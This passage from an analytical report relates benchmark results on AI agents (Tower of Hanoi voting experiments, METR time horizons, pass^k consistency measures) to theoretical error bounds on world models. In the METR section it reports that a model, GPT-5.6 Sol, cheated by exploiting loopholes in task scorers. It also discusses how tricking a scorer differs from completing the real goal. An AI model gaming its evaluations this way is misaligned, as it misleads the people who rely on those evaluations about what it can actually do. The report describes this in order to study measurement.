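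Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that most models failed at three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves. Yet in tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few routes lead to the goal. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles, as the original study had also found. In that study, models solved some Hanoi puzzles of about a hundred moves more than half the time but failed river crossings of about ten.

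### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the twenty-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. They split the task into 1,048,575 calls, one per move. Each call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which became the starting position for the next call.

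Because every call has one right answer and costs little, the system can put the question to the model several times and let the answers vote. It accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, the accepted answer is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. At p = 0.999 and without voting, the chance of finishing a million moves is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. With a lead of three votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion and the whole puzzle succeeds 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. For a 95% chance of success at this p, a lead of two is enough for ten disks and a lead of three for twenty.

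The formula assumes that repeated answers to the same question fail independently. This was nearly true of GPT-4.1 mini, which never got the same move wrong twice in two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. During the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and more so when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, so it tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2.

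This is the deepest goal in any of these tests, because the strategy prescribes every move. The system also had to predict the position after each move, with no simulator to correct it, and it made no mistakes in more than a million moves.

### Moves that a model gets wrong every time

Voting can't help when a model makes the same mistake each time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured error rates move by move for several models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move in puzzles with up to twelve disks, which is low enough for voting to correct. On Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers on a single row must swap places, most moves were almost free of errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time, so majority voting settles on the wrong answer for those moves.

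GPT-5.2's success rate varied irregularly with puzzle length. With one move per call and voting, it solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers of each colour (224 moves), never with 15 (255 moves) and 96% of the time with 16 (288 moves). Pushkin and Abbé then changed what happened when the votes on a move disagreed. The model predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the vote covered these longer predictions. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved all three sizes every time. The hard moves differed between models, so the difficulty seems to come more from the model than from the puzzle.

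Theorem 1 does not cover Checker Jumping itself. Its checkers never move backwards, so a player can't return to an earlier position and try the same move again.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the original design to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again found abrupt drops, often of more than 50 percentage points, beyond a certain puzzle size. They expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to degrade gradually and read the abrupt drops as evidence of brittle shortcuts. But their own formula for success, the reliability per step raised to the number of steps, also predicts a sharp drop for a reasoner that applies the right algorithm and slips occasionally. At 99% reliability per move, success falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. All these models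 have since had successors, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about the systems in use in October 2026.

### Why success and failure settle so little

Twenty disks allow about 3.5 billion positions, and the shortest solution passes through 0.03% of them. In each of these positions, the system of Meyerson and colleagues had to predict the result of only one move. The researchers never asked it to build a different final arrangement or start from a random position. The prompt's strategy would be of little use for such tasks, because it solves only the standard puzzle. A few lines of code can also solve that puzzle without representing the consequences of any move outside the solution.

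The diagnostic goals cover exactly what these tests leave out. With three disks, there are 27 positions, six ways to move from one peg to another and 27 conceivable results, which makes 4,374 transitions to check. For example, the tester could start the agent in some position and offer it two tasks:

- move a disk from peg 1 to peg 2 now, then return to the starting position and move a disk from peg 1 to peg 3, ending in position X;
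- move a disk from peg 1 to peg 3 now, then do the same, ending in any position other than X.

Since Hanoi involves no chance, one such bet of depth 3 is enough to determine a transition exactly for any deterministic agent with δ below 1, and longer goals add no information. A million flawless moves show impressive execution, but correct answers to all 4,374 short bets would be more useful for applying the theorem.

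Even those answers would not show that competence had produced a world model, because the Tower of Hanoi prompt gives the agent the rules instead of leaving it to work out how its environment behaves. Models have also certainly seen the solution in training, because the puzzle is so common in textbooks.

Failure is no more conclusive than success. For example, DeepSeek-R1's δ of 0.82 on the eight-disk puzzle could come from getting the rules wrong or from losing track of the disks during a long answer. The second seems more likely, because the reasoning models did well on the five-disk puzzle, which has the same rules.

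### How reliability per sub-goal limits the guarantee

Where transitions do involve chance, depth matters, and so does an agent's reliability over many sub-goals. Imagine a version of Hanoi in which a disk slips back to its old peg half the time. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose that an agent

- does its part of each sub-goal with probability q, independently of the others,
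- fails the whole goal after a single slip, and
- always picks the better branch of a bet.

Its chance of completing a goal of depth n, relative to the best possible agent, is then qⁿ, so 1−δ = qⁿ. For a transition with P = 0.5, Theorem 1 gives

error ≤ √( 0.5 / ((n−1) qⁿ) )

More depth increases n−1 but decreases qⁿ. Their product, (n−1)qⁿ, is largest when n−1 = −1/ln q, which is close to 1/(1−q). At that depth, the agent completes about 37% as many goals as the best possible agent. For q close to 1, the lowest error bound is about 1.17 × √(1−q), so halving the bound requires a slip rate (1−q) four times lower. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires no more than about one slip in 14,000 sub-goals. Below a q of about 0.85, the bound is uninformative at every depth.

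The table also shows the bound Cifuentes proved for agents that may choose at random. This bound applies to language models that sample their answers. The last column assumes that voting with a lead of three protects every sub-goal.

| Reliability q per sub-goal | Best depth for Theorem 1 | Lowest bound, Theorem 1 | Lowest bound, agent that may choose at random | Lowest bound, Theorem 1 with voting |
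|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.40 | empty | 0.043 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.0012 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.00004 |

DeepSeek-R1's 99.3% per move would correspond to a bound of about 0.10 under Theorem 1 if its reliability on Hanoi moves carried over to diagnostic goals. It may not carry over, because a sub-goal such as "return to state s" can take many moves. Even at 99.9% per move, a return of ten moves succeeds only 99% of the time. Returns are short in Hanoi because the player can undo any move immediately, but they may take more moves in a text adventure or on a computer desktop.

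As with the earlier agent that voted correctly but dropped out of its loops, this agent's choices reveal P much more accurately than the bounds suggest. If it sometimes picked the worse branch, δ would rise and the bound would weaken.

Voting greatly improves the bound because it directly lowers the slip rate, but the full improvement requires very deep goals. The values in the last column require depths of about 730, 970,000 and a billion. Voting also brings a sampled language model closer to the deterministic agent of Theorem 1. A model that prefers one branch 60% of the time chooses it 77% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and 98% of the time when it must lead by ten.

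The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the calculation. A diagnostic goal repeats the same transition m times, so a move that the model usually gets wrong comes up in every attempt. If a model gets such a move right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers this to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. For any transition whose loop includes that move, δ is close to 1 at useful depths and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. For the other transitions, the bound may still be tight. Average reliability over a whole puzzle hides this difference, as GPT-5.2's results with 14, 15 and 16 checkers show.

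## METR's time horizons

Repairing a broken web server has no obvious number of steps, unlike Tower of Hanoi, where a player can count the moves. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures the length of such tasks by the time a skilled person needs to finish them. By this measure, the tasks that successive language models can handle have grown from seconds to many hours. A task that takes a person many hours may not be a deep goal in the sense the world-model theorems require, so this growth alone does not show that the models meet the theorems' premise.

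### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The best models of that period, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the leading model's horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in 79 families, according to a reanalysis by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has written instructions, such as to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that scores the result.

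METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to attempt it, usually about four times in all, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, so *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

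METR then runs the model on every task six times, in a harness that gives it tools and stops it at a limit of tokens and time. In the original suite it ran each model about eight times per task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log( p / (1−p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task with human time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so each doubling of t cut its odds of success by about a third.

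A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs. On tasks they can do, agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it.

### The figures up to December 2026

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 min | 37 s |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
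| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14 h 30 min, corrected to about 12 h | 1 h 3 min before correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

The rows for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from the original suite. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) quoted both GPT-5 values in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads the four hours for Mythos off METR's chart.

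The figure for Opus 4.6 fell because METR had made a mistake in the regularisation of its curve fit, which keeps the fitted parameters away from extreme values. METR (2026) explained in a March note that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR added that results grow more sensitive to such choices as models approach the limit of the suite. Mythos had reached that limit, with an uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long.

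In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem, because its measured horizon depended on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the evaluation, which still contains this finding. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, and by that rule Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, close to that of Opus 4.6. The horizon exceeds 270 hours if those runs count as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Tabbit's *METR*, a page by a browser company, gives about 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and describes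 none of the three estimates as robust.

In the theorems' terms, the three numbers measure success at different goals. An agent that tricks the scorer achieves the goal "the scorer reports success" but not the goal "the program works", so its δ could be 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The trick shows that the agent has information about one part of its environment, the test software, but the agent may have no useful information about the system it was supposed to repair.

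*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, can do without writing out any reasoning first. It estimates a 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the range is rough because Astra came close to the test's ceiling. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems. Neither figure belongs on METR's chart, because a model that isn't allowed to reason in writing is a different agent from the same model in a full harness.

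### From hours to depth

If each sub-goal takes a person ten minutes, a 16-hour task has 96 sub-goals. If the best possible agent always completes the task, an agent that completes it half the time has a failure rate δ of 0.5. For a transition with P = 0.5, Theorem 1 limits the error of the recovered model to √( 0.5 / (95 × 0.5) ), or about 0.10. An observer could apparently use Mythos's choices to estimate the transition probabilities of its environment to within about ten percentage points.

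The ten minutes are arbitrary, though, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Human time per sub-goal | Depth of a 16-hour task | Error allowed by Theorem 1 at δ = 0.5, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 960 | 0.03 |
| 10 minutes | 96 | 0.10 |
| 1 hour | 16 | 0.26 |
| 4 hours | 4 | bound is empty |
| 16 hours | 1 | no bound |

METR's scorers usually check only the final result, so the goal is a single "eventually" sub-goal and the last row is the accurate one. At ten minutes per sub-goal, the same conversion gives GPT-5.6 Sol an error of 0.12, 0.05 or 0.02, depending only on how METR treats the runs in which the model cheated.

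The 50% point is also a poor choice for language models because they sample their outputs. Cifuentes's theorem for agents that choose at random requires δ below 0.5, so it gives no guarantee at the 50% horizon, however long that horizon is. The 80% point, where δ is 0.2, meets this requirement. At ten minutes per sub-goal, Mythos's four-hour 80% horizon corresponds to depth 24, or 11 attempts at a transition. The resulting error bound is 0.36, which is close to the 0.5 at which a bound is uninformative.

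### Where the conversion fails

Even these weak numbers depend on the assumption that the agent's failure rate is 0.5, or 0.2, on each goal. Results on METR's page are a good test of that assumption. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. The 50% therefore mostly reflects how many of the tasks GPT-5 can do.

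People can do most of these tasks, so the best possible agent can too, and GPT-5's δ is 1 or very close to it on the tasks it always fails. Theorem 1 does not apply to an agent with even one such goal. Nayebi's average-regret theorem covers such an agent, but GPT-5's average regret is near 0.5, which makes the error bound nearly useless. Khetarpal and colleagues assume that failures are independent, but GPT-5 repeatedly fails the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had the same problem and added a parameter to their statistical model for the correlation between an agent's runs on the same task.

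METR publishes its raw data, so anyone can count the tasks on which a given model has never succeeded. That count is more useful than the time horizon for judging whether the model meets the theorems' assumptions.

The tasks also take place in separate environments. Theorem 1 concerns an agent that succeeds at many different goals in one environment, but METR usually gives the agent one goal in each setting. Tasks in the same family may share some structure, but the 228 tasks are spread over 79 families, or about three per family. An agent that fixes one bug in a program reveals little about what would happen if it changed any other line.

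METR's definition of a long task excludes the kind of long task in the theorem. METR explains on its page that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. In a long task, each step must depend on what came before, as in debugging a system where every repair exposes a new fault. By that definition, a diagnostic goal with fifty attempts at one transition would be a very short task repeated fifty times.

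Human time is a poor substitute for the number of sub-goals in a task. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for the models and compared this with how long it takes humans. Longer tasks are generally harder, but difficulty is nearly constant between 2 and 30 minutes. If the number of sub-goals were proportional to human time, a 30-minute task would have fifteen times as many as a 2-minute task and yet hardly be more difficult. They conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

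The times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty of the human times included. The doubling time of the trend moved by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves moved more:

- counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises them by 28% to 47%;
- a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

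With the second kind of error, Mythos's 16 hours could stand for 7 hours or 37, and the converted bound for 0.16 or 0.07.

The missing denominator of δ, the best possible agent's success rate, is a smaller problem. METR doesn't know this rate because some tasks may be ambiguous or broken. Assuming it is 100% can only make the agent look worse than it is, so the bound stays valid.

Finally, METR's task suite is too small to represent the theorem's goals. METR evaluates one model with roughly a thousand runs, while the 20-state environment alone needed about 100,000 diagnostic goals. Nearly all the runs also involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and finds similar growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of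 magnitude.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's data that would have made the conversion more respectable. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. If the 50% horizon is h, the success rate on a task of length t is

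p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the same calculation as for an agent with a fixed reliability per puzzle move, but with human minutes in place of moves. A half-life of 16 hours corresponds to 99.3% reliability for every ten minutes. If the model held, a single number would describe the agent, and a tester could use it to estimate the agent's failure rate on goals too long to test.

The constant-rate model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 h. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, the model predicts that the agent fails about 6% of the time, but it failed 20%.

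In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in a short post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had been persuaded by an analysis in which Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution:

p(t) = exp( −(t/λ)^k )

When k = 1, this is the constant-rate model. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and changed little from older models to newer ones. The improvement in newer models came from λ, which stretches the whole curve. The next table compares both versions with METR's figures, using the Opus 4.6 figures as METR first published them.

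| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | 80% horizon at k = 0.6 | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 21 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 min | 280 min | 132 min | 63 min |

Hamilton's curve fits GPT-5 well but does much less well for the two Claude models, whose 80% horizons are even shorter than it predicts. Because of this gap, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other models, but the estimate was about the same. He writes that he is "pretty puzzled", and that the data for any single model are noisy. The 80% horizons in the last column are also noisy, because METR reads them off a fitted curve, and the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where task length hardly affects difficulty. A slightly different success rate in that range would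 change the 80% horizon a lot.

### Uneven difficulty

A falling failure rate has two possible explanations, with opposite consequences for the theorems. Ord's title describes an agent that becomes safer as it progresses through a task, perhaps because the early decisions are the risky ones. But the same curve appears if the agent never changes and the tasks differ in difficulty. Tasks the agent can't do lower the success rate at every length, while tasks it can do keep the rate up at long lengths.

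This takes little unevenness between tasks. Suppose that Opus 4.5 could never do 16% of the tasks, whatever their length, and failed on the rest at a constant rate with a half-life of 6 hours 26 minutes. It would then succeed on 80% of tasks at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, exactly as METR reported. METR's data can't directly distinguish the explanations, because they record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. The available evidence, including the split of GPT-5's results into thirds, favours differences between tasks. Readers of METR's chart also noticed that Opus 4.5 had failed on some tasks that take a person less than a minute, where a constant failure rate would imply 99.8% success. By one reader's count, it completed about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long and about half of those between four and sixteen, so length was not what stopped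 it.

Unevenness also explains why the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widens. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. An agent can get much better at tasks it sometimes completes without improving on the ones it always fails, and whether a worst-case bound exists depends on the ones it always fails.

By contrast, Ord's reading would help the theorems slightly if it were right. At ten minutes per sub-goal and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the lowest error that Theorem 1 can guarantee at any depth is about 0.10 for an agent with a constant failure rate and 0.08 for an agent with k = 0.6, whose success rate falls more slowly on very deep goals. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, the first agent would succeed about 0.1% of the time and the second about 6%. People, who have a k of about 0.37 in Hamilton's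 fit, would succeed about 20% of the time.

The curves disagree most at high reliability. Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that the data don't favour either. For Opus 4.5, METR's two published points imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, compared with about four minutes at a constant rate. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. So nobody knows at what task length these agents have a δ of 0.01, where the theorems would give their best guarantees.

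### Research tasks inside AI companies

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on less tidy work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detail. It estimates how long a person would have needed for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents, and how often the agents completed them alone. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

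These numbers show the same unevenness as METR's. If agents failed at a constant rate, their success rate on a task twice as long would be the square of their rate on the shorter task. That would give 21% for the longer tasks in October and 5% in March, but the agents achieved 35% and 13%. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work suggests why. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models. It also repeats OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rise from March to October may partly reflect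 different tasks as well as better agents.

In September 2026 Naam used an earlier edition of OpenAI's data to argue that progress on real work lagged far behind the benchmarks, and put the 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. In a November follow-up he put it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 at Google. He compared these with horizons that forecasters extrapolate from a general index of AI capabilities, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

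The size of the gap depends on what Naam compares. 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the four hours METR measured directly for Mythos, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR hires. Using different people's working times could therefore account for much of the gap, though not all of it, since OpenAI's agents in October included newer models than Mythos. Searches to December 2026 found no published reply to Naam. METR had already acknowledged much of his case on its page, which describes the tasks as much cleaner than real labour and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

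Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. In effect, he was estimating how often the best possible agent would have succeeded. That success rate is the denominator of δ, and on real work somebody has to guess it.

In one respect, OpenAI's figures suit the theorems better than METR's do. The company's code, clusters and training runs form something like a single environment, in which agents pursue many goals. That environment isn't fixed, since researchers change it every day, and agents can do things there that they can't undo. Still, a low failure rate across many goals in it would be the right kind of evidence. The failure rate in October was at most 0.54 on tasks of two to four hours, but this is an average over the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't bound δ for any particular task. At ten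 minutes per sub-goal, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes amounts to a depth of one or two, and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee at that depth. Monitoring, at 79%, is the most promising area.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard the institute sets for employees, although two of them lead its general capabilities index.

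METR has been changing its suite in the same direction. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations, some with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

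Including tasks like these makes the time horizon fit the theorems' assumptions less well, however well models do on them. A goal in Theorem 1 is a set of states and actions that anyone can check. "Design an evaluation that a METR researcher finds useful" is such a goal only if the environment includes the researcher's verdict. In that case, the transition the agent has to predict is the researcher's opinion.

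## Software, office and customer-service tasks

Researchers also test agents on everyday digital work, such as fixing bugs, filing expense claims and changing a customer's flight. They usually run the agent once on each task and report the share of tasks it completed. That share is an average over tasks, whereas Theorem 1 requires a bound on δ that holds for every goal.

Imagine a set of tasks that the best possible agent always completes, and two agents that each score 80% on it. The uneven agent always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The even agent has an 80% chance on every task, so its δ is 0.2 everywhere. The uneven agent's δ is 1 on a fifth of the tasks. One run per task can't tell the two apart, but five can:

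| | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-case δ | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tasks solved in all of five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 80% | nearly 100% |

A company might well prefer an agent whose success rate varies across tasks, because the company could learn which tasks to keep for its staff. But the worst-case theorems apply only to an agent that performs evenly across tasks.

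### What repeated runs show

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can complete the same customer-service task repeatedly. The agent uses a company's software tools and follows its written rules to serve customers simulated by a language model. A program then checks whether the company's database ends in the correct state. The paper introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed. The best agents of the time, such as GPT-4o, solved fewer than half the tasks in a single run, and their pass^8 was below 25% on the retail tasks.

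The usual counterpart is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimated both from ten runs on each of the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the chance that k runs picked at random from those m all succeeded is

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of c. A task solved in eight runs of ten contributes 56/252, or 0.22, to pass^5. Averaging over all tasks gives the score.

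Newer benchmarks often use three runs. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step work with product tools. The agent must change the product's data exactly as requested and gets no partial credit. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), coding agents write the rules that run inside a game. The next table compares some of these results with what an even agent with the same average would achieve.

| Agent, tasks and number of runs | Average success | Solved every time | Even agent | Solved at least once | Even agent |
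|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, bug fixes, 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10% | 76.2% | 99% |
| DeepSWE-preview, bug fixes, 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 52.9% | 88% |
| Kimi-K3, product tasks, 3 | 73.8% | 58.8% | 40% | 87.6% | 98% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max, game logic, 3 | 45.4% | 27.8% | 9% | 62.5% | 84% |
| Kimi-K3, game logic, 3 | 34.7% | 15.3% | 4% | 51.4% | 72% |

Every row lies between the two imaginary agents. Devstral-2 solved about half the tasks in all five runs, about a quarter in only some runs, and about a quarter in none.

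*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the unevenness directly in 147,002 runs by open-weight coding agents. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 0 for the even agent and 1 for the uneven one, and found values between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four combinations of model and harness studied. An agent that solved 40% of the tasks on every run, another 40% on none and the rest half the time would have a value of 0.8. The three-run results in the table give a value of about 0.5.

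Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to predict from the first 20,000 tokens of a run whether it would succeed. Among runs on the same task, their predictions were no better than chance, although 88% of the runs in their main data set had already executed tests by that point. Most of the variation in these agents' success therefore comes from the task, and the rest looks like luck, at least early in a run. Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem about occasional lapses covers only failures due to luck.

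An agent's average score can stay stable while the tasks it solves change from run to run. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs with GPT-4 each scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

### Consistency and competence

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, with five runs per task. They used τ-bench's airline customers and GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. To measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, they take its success rate p on each task and average

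(2p − 1)²

over the tasks. The even agent gets 0.36 on this measure in the long run, and the uneven agent gets 1. An agent that fails every task every time also gets 1, so a high value is no evidence of a low δ. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they nearly always got them wrong.

Consistency was modest for all 15 models, and an overall reliability score that also covers robustness and calibration improved only slightly over 24 months. Many agents' success also depended on how the request was phrased. Two paraphrases of a request are the same goal in Theorem 1, but the agent may have a different δ for each. Misleading names had the same effect in the bandit games.

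An agent with uneven performance could still satisfy a worst-case bound on a smaller set of goals if someone could tell in advance which goals it is good at. Agents themselves are poor judges of this. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly well.

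### How many runs it takes to bound a failure rate

An agent with a true failure rate of f has a (1−f)^N chance of completing a task in all N runs. If it does, the largest f still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. That f is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When the best possible agent always succeeds, f equals δ, and the exact calculation gives the following numbers of runs.

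| To show that δ on one task is below | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5, the ceiling in Cifuentes's theorem | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

If an agent succeeds in all three runs of a task, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 63%, so benchmarks with three runs per task can't establish a useful bound for any single task. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is about 3/N after N runs with no failures and about 4.7/N with one failure, so a single failure means that more runs are needed to establish the same bound.

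A worst-case bound must also hold for all the tasks at once, and the more tasks there are, the more likely the agent is to pass one by luck despite being weak at it. To be 95% sure that δ is at most 0.2 on each of 100 tasks, a tester needs about 35 flawless runs per task, or 3,500 in total. To be equally sure for the 100,000 diagnostic goals of the 20-state environment, the tester would need about 66 flawless runs per goal, or 6.6 million in total.

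Testing a random sample of tasks takes less work but supports a weaker claim. If a tester draws 300 tasks and finds none that the agent always fails, such tasks probably make up no more than 1% of the whole set. This limits how many goals break the bound, as Khetarpal and colleagues' premise does, but the agent could still always fail an untested task.

Long runs of failures are informative in the same way. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) gives results for 239 software tasks, each run three times in each of twelve configurations. On 61 of the tasks, all 36 runs failed. For a single configuration, three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Pooling all 36 failures puts the average success rate over the configurations below about 8%. If the best possible agent always solved these tasks, the average δ would be at least 0.92. At δ = 0.92,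 Theorem 1 gives no information about a transition with P = 0.5 until the depth exceeds 26.

### Building on one's own code

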